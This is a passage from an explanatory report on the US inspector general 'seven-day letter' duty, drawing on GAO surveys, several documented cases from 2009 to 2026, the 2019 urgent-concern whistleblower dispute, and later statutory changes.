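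A dispute at the Department of the Interior in 2013 and 2014 illustrates the limits of the clause. The House Committee on Natural Resources wanted documents that the IG's office held but that the department claimed were privileged. Mary Kendall, the deputy IG, testified that only the department could assert or waive the privilege, so the committee should take the matter up with the department. She also feared that if her office released the documents, it would lose access to similar ones later. The Texas Law Review article *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* treats her testimony as an example of the dilemma IGs face, because a committee may see such a refusal as a sign that the agency has captured its IG.

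Kendall's case concerned the department's own documents. In a seven-day letter, an IG reports the office's findings and can often explain what went wrong without attaching the privileged records. The agency may still worry about keeping those records secret. In litigation over Operation Fast and Furious, a mismanaged investigation of gun trafficking, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled for the House committee seeking the Justice Department's records. She reasoned that the department's IG had already disclosed much of their subject matter in a public report, which weakened the case for secrecy. The law review article warns that agencies may respond by giving IGs less information. A confidential letter should give agencies less reason to do this than a published report would, but an agency head could reasonably fear that a detailed letter will become public too.

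### Which offices have the duty

Of the 70 IGs that the Congressional Research Service counts, 68 have a seven-day duty. The exceptions are the IGs at GAO and the Capitol Police, which both belong to Congress. A 2022 amendment covers particularly serious or flagrant problems in an IG's own office. When the chair of the Integrity Committee, which investigates alleged wrongdoing by IGs, learns of such a problem, the chair must report it immediately to that IG. The IG then has seven days to send the report to the President, Congress and the agency head.

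### An invented example

The agency and events in this example are fictional. The Federal Dam Service inspects 900 dams. On a Monday in March, an auditor in its IG's office compares travel records with inspection reports and finds that engineers approved 14 dams they never visited. The auditor double-checks the records and tells the IG on Wednesday. Several of the dams are upstream of towns, so the IG decides the problem is particularly serious. She delivers a two-page letter to the agency's director on Thursday, which is day 0.

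On Friday, day 1, the director asks her to withdraw the letter until the engineers can explain themselves, and she refuses. The weekend counts as days 2 and 3. On Monday, day 4, the agency's lawyers notice that the letter names a confidential informant in an open criminal investigation. They delete the name, and the director explains the deletion in his comments. By Wednesday, day 6, he has added two pages arguing that contractors had looked at nine of the dams. He leaves the rest of the IG's text unchanged, as required.

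The director sends both documents to the committees on Thursday, day 7. The IG has made no recommendations, because she doesn't yet know which dams are unsafe. Neither she nor the director has to publish the letter, and people in the towns below the dams may not hear about it for months.

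## How many seven-day letters have been sent, and about what

Seven-day letters are extremely rare. Nobody keeps a running total, so the evidence consists of a few surveys of inspectors general, conducted years apart, and a handful of letters that became public.

### The surveys

The oldest count comes from a committee of the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, a body that coordinated the IGs' work. The committee surveyed IGs in June 1986 and updated the results in 1989. According to GAO, it found that seven IGs had sent a total of ten seven-day letters. GAO doesn't give a starting date, but the survey presumably went back to the first appointments under the 1978 Act, which would mean about one letter a year.

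GAO asked about seven-day letters in a questionnaire for its January 1999 study. None of the 56 IGs who replied had sent one between January 1, 1990, and April 30, 1998. Only the CIA's IG did not reply. Over those eight and a third years, about 57 offices would have produced some 950 semiannual reports, a rough estimate because the number of offices varied.

In 2011, GAO surveyed 62 IGs and found that only one had used a seven-day letter. The survey covered the three years from the start of fiscal 2008, according to Federal News Network's *Issa seeks closer relationship between IGs, Congress*. The same offices would have issued about 370 semiannual reports in that time.

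According to the network's article, Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, asked 73 IGs on August 3, 2012, how many seven-day letters each had issued since January 2009 and whether there was any serious wrongdoing they had never reported to Congress. He also asked about the circumstances of each letter (Government Executive, 2012).

The answers could have been a very good record of seven-day letters, but Issa does not seem to have published a total. One available answer comes from the Department of Transportation's office of inspector general (DOT OIG, 2012). The office had sent no seven-day letters and knew of no particularly serious or flagrant problem that Congress had not heard about. In the same period, it had provided testimony or written statements for 31 congressional hearings.

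| Period | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1989 | IGs' council, cited by GAO | Survey in 1986, updated in 1989 | Ten letters from seven IGs |
| January 1990 to April 1998 | GAO, 1999 | Anonymous questionnaire; 56 of 57 IGs replied | None |
| About three years from October 2007 | GAO, 2011 | Survey of 62 IGs | One IG had used the letter |
| January 2009 to August 2012 | Issa's request to 73 IGs | Written answers | Transportation: none; no known total |

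All of these figures depend on what IGs reported about themselves. GAO couldn't follow up on the anonymous answers it received in 1998. Of the 47 IGs in office that June, 30 had held their posts for five years or less and would have needed old files or long-serving staff to know about a letter from 1990. The survey may have missed a letter or two, but probably not many more, because staff are unlikely to forget something so unusual.

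Seven-day letters seem to have been less rare in the 1980s than in the 1990s. If there were 16 to 20 IGs on average over ten years, each office sent a letter about once every 16 to 20 years. At that rate, the offices of the 1990s would have sent 24 to 30 letters, but they sent none. Many of the newer offices served small agencies, where less can go badly wrong, but the 27 presidential IGs alone would have sent about a dozen. Congressional staff have cited Kaiser and Duffy's 1998 review for an average of one letter a year across all IGs, which fits the 1980s but not the 1990s.

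The surveys also leave out about half of the Act's history. None covers the period from May 1998 to September 2007, and nobody seems to have done a systematic count since Issa's request. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 guide to IGs explains the seven-day letter but gives no figure for its use. At least three IG letters from 2013 to 2019 became public, more than GAO found in its survey of the 1990s. IGs may have become slightly more willing to send them, or the public may hear about more of them now that IGs post documents online.

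### The EPA administrator's chief of staff, 2019

On October 29, 2019, the acting IG at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent a seven-day letter to Andrew Wheeler, the agency's administrator. The EPA OIG's *"Seven Day Letter" to Administrator Wheeler* (2019) reported two refusals to cooperate fully and provide information, one during an audit and one during an administrative investigation. Both centered on Ryan Jackson, the agency's chief of staff.

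Wheeler had until November 5 to forward the letter to Congress. The IG's office published it on November 6, so it was confidential for eight days. Publication pressured the agency and made sure the committees could read the complaint.

EPA's general counsel responded with a legal memorandum, and the acting IG replied on November 7. According to the EPA OIG's (2019) summary, the acting IG called the Inspector General Act "unambiguous" and argued that it requires timely access to all records and other materials "without qualification". The two sides evidently disagreed about whether an IG's right to information has limits.

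The acting IG had a strong argument for obtaining documents. But the passage quoted in the reply refers to records and materials, so it is less helpful if an official has refused to answer questions. It is unclear whether the office ever got the information it wanted.

### The Chemical Safety Board's private email, 2013

The EPA's IG is also the IG for the Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. In September 2013, Arthur Elkins, then the IG for both, sent the board's chairman a seven-day letter about withheld emails. He described the dispute to the House oversight committee in June 2014 (Elkins 2014, in *Lack of cooperation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board*).

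It began with a complaint in February 2013 that board officials were using private email accounts for official business. In May, Elkins's office made three requests for work-related messages that the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, had sent from private accounts since January 2012. A private attorney working for the board handed over some records, several heavily redacted. He withheld others under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, or a related protection for lawyers' work.

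The office asked again in July, and on August 7 Moure-Eraso refused. The next day, Elkins warned that he would send a seven-day letter unless the records arrived by August 23. The board asked for more time and got until August 29. On August 27, one of its lawyers acknowledged that the board had the documents, but two days later Moure-Eraso refused again. Elkins sent the letter on September 5.

The chairman's reason was that giving privileged documents to the IG would waive the privilege, so people in legal disputes with the board could demand them too. An opponent in court might then learn the board's legal strategy. PEER, an advocacy group, noted that a former White House ethics lawyer had advised the board that waiver was a real danger. The concern may have been more plausible because the board's IG worked mainly at another agency.

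Elkins replied that the board was wrong about the waiver, and that the waiver question made no difference because the Act gave IGs access to all agency records, with no exception for privileged ones. His reading of the Act is more convincing than the board's. The board's position would also have let a chairman withhold evidence about his own conduct by routing it through a lawyer.

The board forwarded the seven-day letter to Congress with its response, as the Act required, but still withheld the emails. Nine months later, Elkins told the committee that his office was "still in the same position" and that the letter was "without teeth" unless Congress followed up.

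The committee held its hearing on June 19, 2014, 287 days after Elkins sent the letter, and then directed the board to hand over the emails. The board sent some documents on June 26. Elkins complained that none of them was an email from the chairman's private account, according to The Hill's *Chemical board still not cooperating, investigator says* (2014).

The board later supplied more records and removed redactions, which allowed the IG's office to finish its investigation. In March 2015, Patrick Sullivan, who ran the office's investigations, testified to the committee that the chairman and two senior officials had used private email for board business and had not preserved the messages as official records (Sullivan, 2015, *The EPA OIG's Oversight of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board*). Investigators also concluded that the chairman and the board's general counsel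 had deliberately used private email to keep some business off the board's systems.

Elkins sent the investigation report to the President on January 22, 2015, because nobody else had authority over the chairman. Government Executive's *Embattled Safety Agency Head Used Personal Email* (2015) reported that the investigation found a violation of the Federal Records Act and that the chairman blamed a "hostile environment" for his decision to keep the emails private. The chairman told the White House that all three officials had followed the IG's advice on preserving email since March 2013. But Sullivan's office had found a message among the three on private accounts dated August 21, 2013, during the dispute over access. Sullivan still couldn't say with confidence that the board had handed over everything the letter requested.

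The seven-day letter informed Congress on time, but the board started to relent only after the committee held a hearing and told it to produce the emails.

### A conflict of interest at the labor board, 2018

The National Labor Relations Board decides disputes between employers, workers and unions. On February 9, 2018, its IG, David Berry, invoked the seven-day rule when he reported that one of the board's members should not have taken part in an important ruling (Berry, 2018, *Notification of a Serious and Flagrant Problem and/or Deficiency*).

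The ruling, *Hy-Brand*, overturned an earlier decision, *Browning-Ferris*. Both concerned when a company counts as a joint employer of workers supplied by another firm. William Emanuel, a board member, had voted with the majority in *Hy-Brand*. His former law firm represented a staffing company in *Browning-Ferris*, and the President's ethics pledge barred appointees from taking part in a "particular matter" in which their former employer represented a party.

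Emanuel had a conflict only if the two cases were legally the same matter. They involved different companies, but Berry concluded that the majority had effectively merged them. The majority had copied the dissent from *Browning-Ferris* wholesale into its own opinion and relied on that case's facts and arguments. Soon after the decision, it directed the board's general counsel to ask a court to send *Browning-Ferris* back to the board. Berry called the result a "do over" for the companies and workers in the first case.

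Berry did not decide whether Emanuel had committed misconduct, because he said doing so was not appropriate in this kind of notification. He recommended that the board consult its ethics official about what to do with the ruling and review how it handled conflicts of interest in general.

The board vacated *Hy-Brand* within a month. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *War at the NLRB*, an article on the committee's website, places this after the IG's report, and the two are almost certainly connected, since the conflict was the report's main subject. On March 9, a motion asked the board to reconsider, arguing among other things that it had exceeded its legal authority. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Growing Scandal at National Labor Relations Board*, which supported the motion, called the decision to vacate a "rash judgement." The institute favored the outcome of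 *Hy-Brand*, but its objection to the board's speed had some merit, because the IG's theory that two separate cases had become one was unusual.

This letter probably worked faster than the 2013 letter about the Chemical Safety Board because its recipients could fix the problem themselves. Berry addressed it to the three board members other than Emanuel, whereas Elkins had to write to the official whose emails he wanted.

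The labor board letter, *Notification of a Serious and Flagrant Problem and/or Deficiency* (2018), also shows why these letters are hard to count. Oversight.gov, the website where most IGs post reports, gives it the short title "7-Day Letter" but lists its report type as "Other," so a search by type would not separate it from other miscellaneous documents.

### The AmeriCorps settlement, 2009

GAO's 2011 summary does not name the one IG who used the letter. It was probably Gerald Walpin, the IG at the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer program. He delivered a special report to the corporation's acting chief executive, Nicola Goren, on May 6, 2009, within the three years GAO covered.

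Walpin objected to a settlement with St. HOPE Academy, a nonprofit in Sacramento, and two of its leaders. One was Kevin Johnson, its former chief executive, who had since become the city's mayor. Walpin's office had accused the nonprofit of misusing AmeriCorps grants, for example by assigning members to run personal errands for Johnson. In September 2008 the corporation suspended the nonprofit, Johnson and another official from receiving federal grants.

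Under the April 2009 settlement, the nonprofit agreed to repay about $424,000, half of what it had received. Around $74,000 was due immediately and the other $350,000 over ten years. The settlement also ended Johnson's suspension. Walpin doubted that the nonprofit could pay and thought the corporation had confused whether the nonprofit owed money with whether its leaders could be trusted with future grants. He wrote that the settlement left the impression "that relief from a suspension can be bought," as quoted in Youth Today's *National Service Agency Firing Draws Heat* (2009).

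Goren forwarded the report to Congress on May 12, one day before the deadline. Youth Today reports that she did not include her comments because a complaint about Walpin's conduct in the matter was pending before the IGs' council. The Congressional Research Service later said the complaint did not affect the requirement for comments. The Corporation for National and Community Service (2009) gave a slightly different account, writing that its "initial comments" had included a copy of the acting U.S. attorney's announcement of the settlement.

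On June 11, President Obama fired Walpin, who had delivered the report 36 days earlier. A week after the firing, Goren sent the Senate a three-page letter with nearly 60 pages of attachments. Youth Today's *New Documents Explain CNCS Firing* (2009) identifies this submission as the corporation's comments on Walpin's report. Goren wrote that Walpin's own actions had raised serious doubts about his objectivity. The White House also said Walpin had seemed disoriented in a meeting.

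Walpin had told congressional staff before sending the report that he expected retaliation. The dates are consistent with retaliation but do not rule out the White House's explanation. His relations with management had broken down over other matters as well as the report. Two weeks after he delivered it, the corporation's general counsel listed several complaints about him in a memorandum, *Gerald Walpin's Performance and Conduct as Inspector General* (Trinity 2009), including that he had submitted his "Seven Day" report contrary to the applicable provisions.

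It is debatable whether Walpin's report counts as a seven-day letter. The text published by his office, the CNCS OIG, cites the general duty to keep Congress fully and currently informed rather than the seven-day provision. But Walpin used the seven-day procedure, and Goren forwarded the report within the deadline. IGs answering a survey about whether they have used the letter could easily give different answers about a case like this.

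### Whether most letters are about access to information

Two of the four letters concern an agency's refusal to give the IG information:

| Date | IG | Main problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Corporation for National and Community Service | Terms of a settlement over misused grants | President fired the IG; agency defended the settlement |
| September 2013 | Chemical Safety Board | Refusal to hand over emails | Board began to comply after a hearing nine months later |
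| February 2018 | National Labor Relations Board | Member's conflict of interest | Board vacated the ruling within a month |
| October 2019 | EPA | Two refusals to cooperate | Agency counsel disputed the IG's legal position; outcome unclear |

Access is therefore the most common subject among these letters, but the evidence is limited. The same IG's office sent both access letters, and GAO does not give the subjects of the ten letters from the 1980s. IGs may also be more likely to publicize a dispute over access than a problem the agency is willing to fix, because they need outside help to win the dispute.

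All four letters concerned decisions or conduct at or near the top of the agency. None was about an immediate physical danger, such as an unsafe dam.

Most access disputes never lead to a seven-day letter. The law has a separate procedure for these disputes. An IG reports an unreasonable refusal to the agency head, and there is no seven-day deadline for telling Congress. IGs also complain to Congress directly. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 47 of them once signed a joint letter to lawmakers about agencies that withheld records.

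Published seven-day letters dated after 2019 are hard to find, although IGs have had plenty of disputes that might have justified one. In May 2025, the Education Department's acting IG, René Rocque, wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees about her review of the department's workforce cuts. The Department of Education OIG (2025) said officials had withheld most of the information it requested, canceled interviews with staff and insisted that a department lawyer attend any new ones. The department argued that some of the material was part of its internal deliberations and the subject of lawsuits.

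Rocque sent the letter directly to the committees under what she called her "dual reporting requirement" and copied the secretary. President Trump removed her as acting IG 12 days later, on June 4, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

A similar case that November may have involved an unsent seven-day letter. Joe Allen, the acting IG at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, lost his post as he was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office. MortgagePoint's *Trump Administration Removes FHFA Inspector General Joe Allen* (2025) attributes this account to three people who spoke to Reuters. They said the agency's director would typically be notified of such a letter, but Reuters couldn't establish whether he had been.

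Notice to the director would be consistent with either a seven-day letter or an ordinary letter with a courtesy copy, like Rocque's. Government Executive (2025) noted that the two removals were similar. Senator Reed's office (2025) complained in a letter to the President that the administration had not given Congress advance notice of Allen's removal or explained it.

The largest recent dispute is at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The DHS Office of Inspector General has reported delays and refusals since the fall of 2021 in semiannual reports, quarterly reports and reports required by other laws. On March 2, 2026, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari wrote to the leaders of three committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. The office listed 11 denials of access. One involved an immigration enforcement database that the office had used for about ten years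 before the department ended its access. Another was delaying a review related to the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

Cuffari had asked the secretary for help on December 19, 2025. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied on January 30 that Cuffari's office would have to justify its requests further. According to Cuffari's letter, Percival objected to unlimited, real-time access to the department's systems and warned against "fishing expeditions." Cuffari answered that he had never asked for unlimited access and that the department had no legal basis for its conditions.

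If Cuffari's December letter had been a seven-day letter, the secretary would have had to send it to Congress by December 26. Instead, the committees received his complaint 73 days after he wrote to her. He attached Percival's reply because Percival's assistant had asked him to include it if he went to Congress. The committees therefore got both sides of the dispute, as they would have with a seven-day letter, but from the IG instead of the secretary.

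## What happens when an official does not forward a report

In the forwarding step, a seven-day letter reaches Congress only if the agency head sends it. The heads of AmeriCorps and the Chemical Safety Board sent theirs. The best evidence of what happens after a refusal comes from the intelligence agencies, where a closely related procedure failed in 2019.

### The urgent-concern procedure

Intelligence employees who want to report wrongdoing often have classified evidence, and they may break the law by showing it to the wrong person. In 1998 Congress gave them a lawful way to report to its two intelligence committees. A 2010 law added a similar process through a new official, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all the intelligence agencies. This inspector general's agency head is the Director of National Intelligence.

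The procedure applies to an "urgent concern", which means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity; a false statement to Congress about such an activity; or retaliation against an employee who reported an urgent concern. Disagreements about policy don't count.

Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, an employee or contractor submits a complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 calendar days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director, who has seven calendar days to forward it to the committees with any comments. A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days.

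| | Seven-day letter | Urgent concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the problem | The IG | An intelligence employee or contractor |
| Time for the IG to check it | None set; the IG must report immediately | 14 days |
| Time for the agency head to forward it | Seven days | Seven days |
| Who receives it | Committees that oversee the agency | House and Senate intelligence committees |
| Explicit way around the agency head | None | Employee may go to the committees, under conditions |

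In a seven-day letter, the IG vouches for a finding by the IG's own office. In an urgent-concern case, the IG passes on someone else's allegation after a quick check that it is credible, which is a much lower standard than proof.

The employee may go directly to the committees if the IG does not find the complaint credible or fails to pass it on accurately. The employee must first give the director, through the IG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress. The employee must also obtain and follow the director's instructions on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for the director to give them.

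An employee whom the IG doubts can go to Congress, but the law oddly has no similar provision for when a director receives a credible complaint and does not forward it. An employee whom the IG believes may therefore have to wait for the director.

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community has a partial remedy that the Inspector General Act does not spell out for other IGs. This IG must report immediately to the committees, without going through the director, if the IG and the director can't resolve a difference that affects the IG's duties, or if the IG has tried everything else and still can't get important documents. This IG also has an ordinary seven-day reporting duty, separate from the procedure for employees' complaints.

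### The complaint of August 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee who had worked on assignment at the White House filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, then the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The complaint alleged that President Trump had used a July 25 phone call to press Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to help him get reelected, and that White House officials had restricted access to records of the call. *Interfering with the Watchman* (Coogle, 2020) gives a detailed account of what followed.

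Atkinson saw some signs of possible political bias in the complainant but still found the complaint credible. On August 26, the last day allowed, he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. If the seven-day deadline applied, Maguire had until September 2.

Maguire later testified that he went to the White House first because he thought executive privilege might cover much of the complaint and he had no power to waive it. This gave the White House an early say in how a complaint about the President was handled. Maguire's office also consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives authoritative legal advice within the executive branch. On September 3, a day after the deadline, the Office of Legal Counsel answered that he did not have to forward the complaint.

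Atkinson disagreed, but he did not send the complaint to Congress himself. On September 9 he wrote to Adam Schiff and Devin Nunes, the chairman and senior Republican of the House intelligence committee (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He told them that he had received a complaint he considered credible and urgent and that Maguire did not think he had to forward it, but he did not reveal what it alleged.

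By September 13, Schiff had subpoenaed Maguire for the complaint and his testimony, and the director's general counsel had replied that Maguire had no legal duty to provide the complaint. Atkinson then told Congress that he and Maguire were at an impasse.

On September 18, The Washington Post reported that the complaint involved Trump's communications with a foreign leader. The next day, as Atkinson briefed the committee in private, news outlets reported that the complaint concerned Ukraine. Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry on September 24, and the White House released a summary of the call on September 25.

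On the morning of September 26, Maguire gave the House committee a redacted copy of the complaint. The committee published it and questioned him in public the same day. That was 45 days after the employee filed the complaint and 24 days after the date by which Atkinson thought Congress should have had it.

### The Justice Department's argument

The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the complaint fell outside the statute, and did not rely on executive privilege. The lawyers noted that laws requiring officials to disclose classified or diplomatic material to Congress could raise constitutional problems, but the complaint was outside the statute in their view, so they did not need to resolve them.

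In 2019, the relevant part of the definition covered serious problems "relating to the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" that was within the director's authority and involved classified information. The lawyers reasoned that a President's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity, and that the President was not part of the intelligence community as Congress had defined it.

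They supported this with the general principle that IGs check how an agency does its job but don't do the job themselves. In 2001 a federal appeals court had held that the Transportation Department's IG exceeded his authority by involving himself in a routine agency investigation. By the same logic, Atkinson could review how well the director dealt with foreign interference in elections, but he could not investigate the interference itself.

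The lawyers accepted that outsiders' conduct could sometimes qualify, such as conspiring with an intelligence official or defrauding an intelligence agency. They saw nothing like that in this complaint.

The lawyers reasoned that each step of the procedure applies only to an urgent concern, so the law does not require the director to forward a complaint that does not meet that definition. They added that another law still required officials to refer allegations of possible crimes to the Justice Department. The department's Criminal Division already had this allegation.

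The argument is strong as a reading of the definition, because Congress could have covered every serious violation of law that an intelligence employee learned about, but it chose narrower words. The referral to the Criminal Division is less reassuring, because the Justice Department answers to the President, who was the subject of the complaint, and because the referral does not inform Congress.

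### The inspectors general's reply

On October 22, IGs from across the government answered in a joint letter. Techdirt's *More Than 50 Federal Watchdogs Sign Letter Condemning OLC Decision* (2019) lists the IGs for the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State Department among the signers. The Justice Department's own IG wrote the letter, according to Euronews (2019).

The IGs disputed the reading of the definition on two grounds. First, they argued that the director has a broad mandate over intelligence related to national security and a specific duty to assess foreign interference in elections. It made no sense to them that he could not review the cause of that interference. Second, they wrote that misuse of an intelligence system could itself be an urgent concern, and pointed to the allegation that White House officials had put the record of the call on a highly classified computer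 system to keep people from seeing it.

They put more weight on who gets to decide. They argued that Congress had given the decision to the IG because the IG was independent and had the expertise to assess the allegations. The Office of Legal Counsel, they said, had not identified a constitutional reason to withhold the complaint and had "substituted its judgment" for the IG's.

In their letter, reposted by the blogger gwc (2019), the IGs also wrote that the urgent-concern procedure mirrors the seven-day rule in the 1978 Act. They argued that if the opinion stood, an agency head who received a seven-day letter could ask the same lawyers whether the problem was "serious" or "flagrant", and withhold the letter if the lawyers thought it wasn't. The IGs called that "wholly inconsistent" with the Act.

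Finally, they warned that employees throughout the government would stop reporting wrongdoing if they expected their disclosures to go nowhere or to bring retaliation.

The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied three days later. It answered the point about the director's mandate by saying that an interest in election interference did not make every report about it a report about an intelligence activity. It also noted that Atkinson had not relied on the allegation about the computer system when he found the complaint urgent. Maguire had also testified that the White House's handling of the transcript was outside his authority.

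The office relied on the statute's text, which required the IG to determine whether a complaint "appears credible" but in 2019 did not specify who determined whether it was an urgent concern. The office argued that every official with a duty under a statute has to check that the statute applies. Otherwise, an IG could label a complaint about cafeteria prices an urgent concern and oblige the director to send it to Congress.

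The office also wrote that its opinion had not weakened any law protecting employees from retaliation. This answers only part of the IGs' warning, because an employee who is safe from retaliation may still see no point in reporting something that the director can keep from Congress.

As the law was worded in 2019, the Justice Department had the better argument about the definition and at least a respectable one about who decides. But the IGs better understood that Congress set a deadline because an agency head might not want to send a damaging complaint. If the agency head can also decide whether the deadline applies, it mostly constrains officials who would have forwarded the complaint anyway.

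Coogle focuses on this second problem. She argues that the Justice Department should not have overridden the IG's decision, because the whole procedure depends on the IG's independence. She takes no position on whether the complaint met the definition.

### What got the complaint released

Both sides trace the release of the complaint to Atkinson's letter of September 9. Coogle credits the letter and the pressure that Congress then put on Maguire. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the letter began a process of accommodation with Congress that "led directly" to the President's decision to release the complaint. It cited this as evidence that the system had worked, since the law let Atkinson report his disagreement and Maguire had supported his doing so.

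Atkinson told the committee that a complaint existed, and the committee could then demand the complaint itself. He did not have to leak anything or defy the legal opinion.

But the notice alone did not get the complaint to Congress. The subpoena didn't produce it immediately either, and Maguire was still withholding it when the press reported its subject. He said he could release it only after the White House had published its summary of the call, which removed his concern about executive privilege. The White House published the summary one day after the announcement of an impeachment inquiry. The dates don't show how much the committee's demands contributed and how much the press reports did, but the President made the final decision under extraordinary political pressure, which a complaint about an overpriced satellite contract would not have created.

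The employee had another lawful way to alert Congress. Since 2014, the law has allowed someone who has filed an urgent-concern complaint to tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that they filed it and on what date. This provision does not allow them to describe the complaint. A committee that knows the date can at least ask what happened once 21 days have passed.

### Whether a court could have ordered it

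The employee almost certainly could not have won a court order. The law provides that actions by the director or the IG under the urgent-concern procedure "shall not be subject to judicial review". Federal administrative law generally treats a failure to act as a form of agency action, so an argument that failing to forward a complaint is not an "action" would be weak.

The House committee was in a better position because it had its own subpoena, and the ban on judicial review covers only actions under the urgent-concern procedure. The committee could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, as the House did in the Fast and Furious litigation. The administration could then have claimed executive privilege, and the court would have had to weigh the committee's needs against the confidentiality of the President's diplomacy. Such cases are slow, and a right to receive a report within seven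 days is much less useful if enforcing it takes a year.

The ordinary seven-day rule does not bar judicial review. In principle, a court can order an official to perform a clear legal duty, and sending a letter to Congress is a very clear one. It is harder to find someone to bring the case. An IG who sued would be asking a court to settle a dispute between two officials of the same branch, and the Act doesn't give IGs an express right to sue. A committee would first need to know that the letter existed, and by then it could subpoena the letter or ask the IG about it.

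Political pressure from the committees is therefore the main practical way to make an official forward a report, and it works only if someone tells the committees that the report is overdue.

### Changes in the law since 2019

In March 2022, Congress settled the dispute over who decides whether a complaint is a matter of urgent concern. The U.S. Code now gives the IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to make that determination. A director can no longer withhold a complaint because the Justice Department reads the definition more narrowly than the IG does.

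In December 2022 Congress also widened the definition to cover any intelligence activity of the federal government, provided that the problem is a matter of national security and more than a policy disagreement. The activity no longer has to be within the director's authority or involve classified information.

The wider definition might not have changed the Justice Department's view of the 2019 complaint, because the problem must still relate to an intelligence activity, and the department mainly argued that the President's call was not one. The change in who decides whether a complaint qualifies would have mattered much more. Atkinson's finding would have been final within the executive branch, and Maguire would have needed another reason, such as executive privilege, to withhold the complaint.

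Congress had reacted similarly before. Coogle describes two narrow readings of whistleblower laws that the Office of Legal Counsel issued in the 1990s, after questions from the CIA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress passed legislation to fill the gaps each reading exposed.

The parallel procedure for IGs at individual agencies is harder to follow. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, an unofficial copy of the law from September 2026, prints the old definition in the main text and the 2022 amendments in a note, as happened with the semiannual report. A 2024 change also affects the timing. Under this version, the IG's 14 days begin when the employee confirms that they intend to report to Congress, which may be long after their first complaint.

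The 2022 amendments did not add a penalty for a director who misses the deadline, lift the ban on judicial review, or let an employee contact the committees directly when the director refuses to forward a credible complaint.

### A complaint about the director

A complaint about the Director of National Intelligence reached Congress in early 2026, after months of delay. The delay was longer than the 21-day schedule allows, but that alone does not establish that anyone broke the law.

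The director's seven days begin only if the IG finds a complaint credible and forwards it. If the IG does not, the employee can still take it to the committees, but only after getting the director's instructions on how to do so securely. Such instructions can be necessary when the material is highly classified. They also let the director control when a complaint about the director's own conduct reaches the committees, and the law sets no limit on how long the director can take to provide them.

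The law's conflict-of-interest rule doesn't help when a complaint is about the Director of National Intelligence. Under the parallel procedure, an agency head who decides that he or she has a conflict returns the complaint to the IG, who sends it to the director instead. This works for complaints about the heads of other intelligence agencies, but a complaint about the director would go back to the director.

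A different provision offers a better way to reach Congress. If the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community conducts an investigation that focuses on an intelligence official whom the President appoints, including the director, the IG must immediately notify the committees and send them a report directly. But the IG must first open an investigation, and an IG who doubts the allegations might not.

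A simple fix would be to give the director a deadline for providing security instructions, and to let the IG provide them if the director misses it or is the subject of the complaint. The IG's staff already handle the same classified material.

### What this means for seven-day letters

The 2022 rule about who decides whether a matter qualifies covers only urgent concerns. Congress did not change the seven-day rule in the same way, so an agency head could still try the Justice Department's 2019 argument and claim that a problem isn't "particularly serious or flagrant".

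The argument would be weaker for seven-day letters. The 2019 opinion relied on a detailed definition of "urgent concern", while the Act leaves "serious" and "flagrant" undefined and ties the duty to what the IG becomes aware of. That wording suggests that Congress wanted the IG to decide which problems qualify. Still, an agency head who wanted an excuse for delay could ask for a legal opinion and wait for the answer, and the IG would have no quick way to challenge the delay.

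Most IGs can often publish their letters, as the EPA Office of Inspector General (2019) did with its letter about the chief of staff. Once a letter is public, an agency head gains very little by holding it back. Atkinson could not have published a classified complaint.

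## Why inspectors general rarely send the letter

Agency heads have had few chances to hold back a seven-day letter, because IGs rarely write one. IGs usually say they don't need to, since agencies give in when threatened with a letter or fix the problem before a threat is needed. There are less flattering explanations too. IGs have easier ways to reach Congress, the Act is vague about when a letter is due, and an IG who sends one can lose the agency head's cooperation or even the job.

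Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The best-supported one, at least for recent years, is that inspectors general have easier routes than the letter. There is some evidence that threatening to send the letter works, but surprisingly little.

### The threat of a letter

For its January 1999 study, GAO asked IGs how useful they found the seven-day letter, though none had sent one in more than eight years. Of the 22 presidential IGs who answered, 12 found it useful to a great or very great extent. For agency-appointed IGs, GAO reported 20 of 24 in its text, but the percentages in its chart work out to about 15. Adding the IGs who chose "moderate extent" brings the total to only 19, so the 20 is probably a mistake. Using the lower figure, 27 of 46 IGs rated the letter highly. Another ten said they had no basis to judge.

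Three IGs told GAO that threatening to send a letter gets immediate results. Another had twice threatened to send one, and the agency did what the IG asked both times. GAO also cites a House committee's 1988 review of the Act, which found that IGs regarded the letter as a last resort for forcing an agency to act.

In all, four of 56 IGs described threats that worked. Because the answers were anonymous, GAO couldn't ask what the disputes were about or how long the agencies had been stalling. The best-documented threat failed. Arthur Elkins warned the Chemical Safety Board's chairman in August 2013 that a letter was coming, and the chairman refused again three weeks later. But the public record is biased toward failures, since a successful threat leaves no letter to publish.

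The threat of a seven-day letter should work best when the agency head can easily comply. Handing over a late travel file is much less painful than a hearing. But an official who would have to hand over evidence of their own misconduct may prefer the hearing, so the threat is weakest in some of the cases where Congress most needs the information.

### Problems settled before a letter

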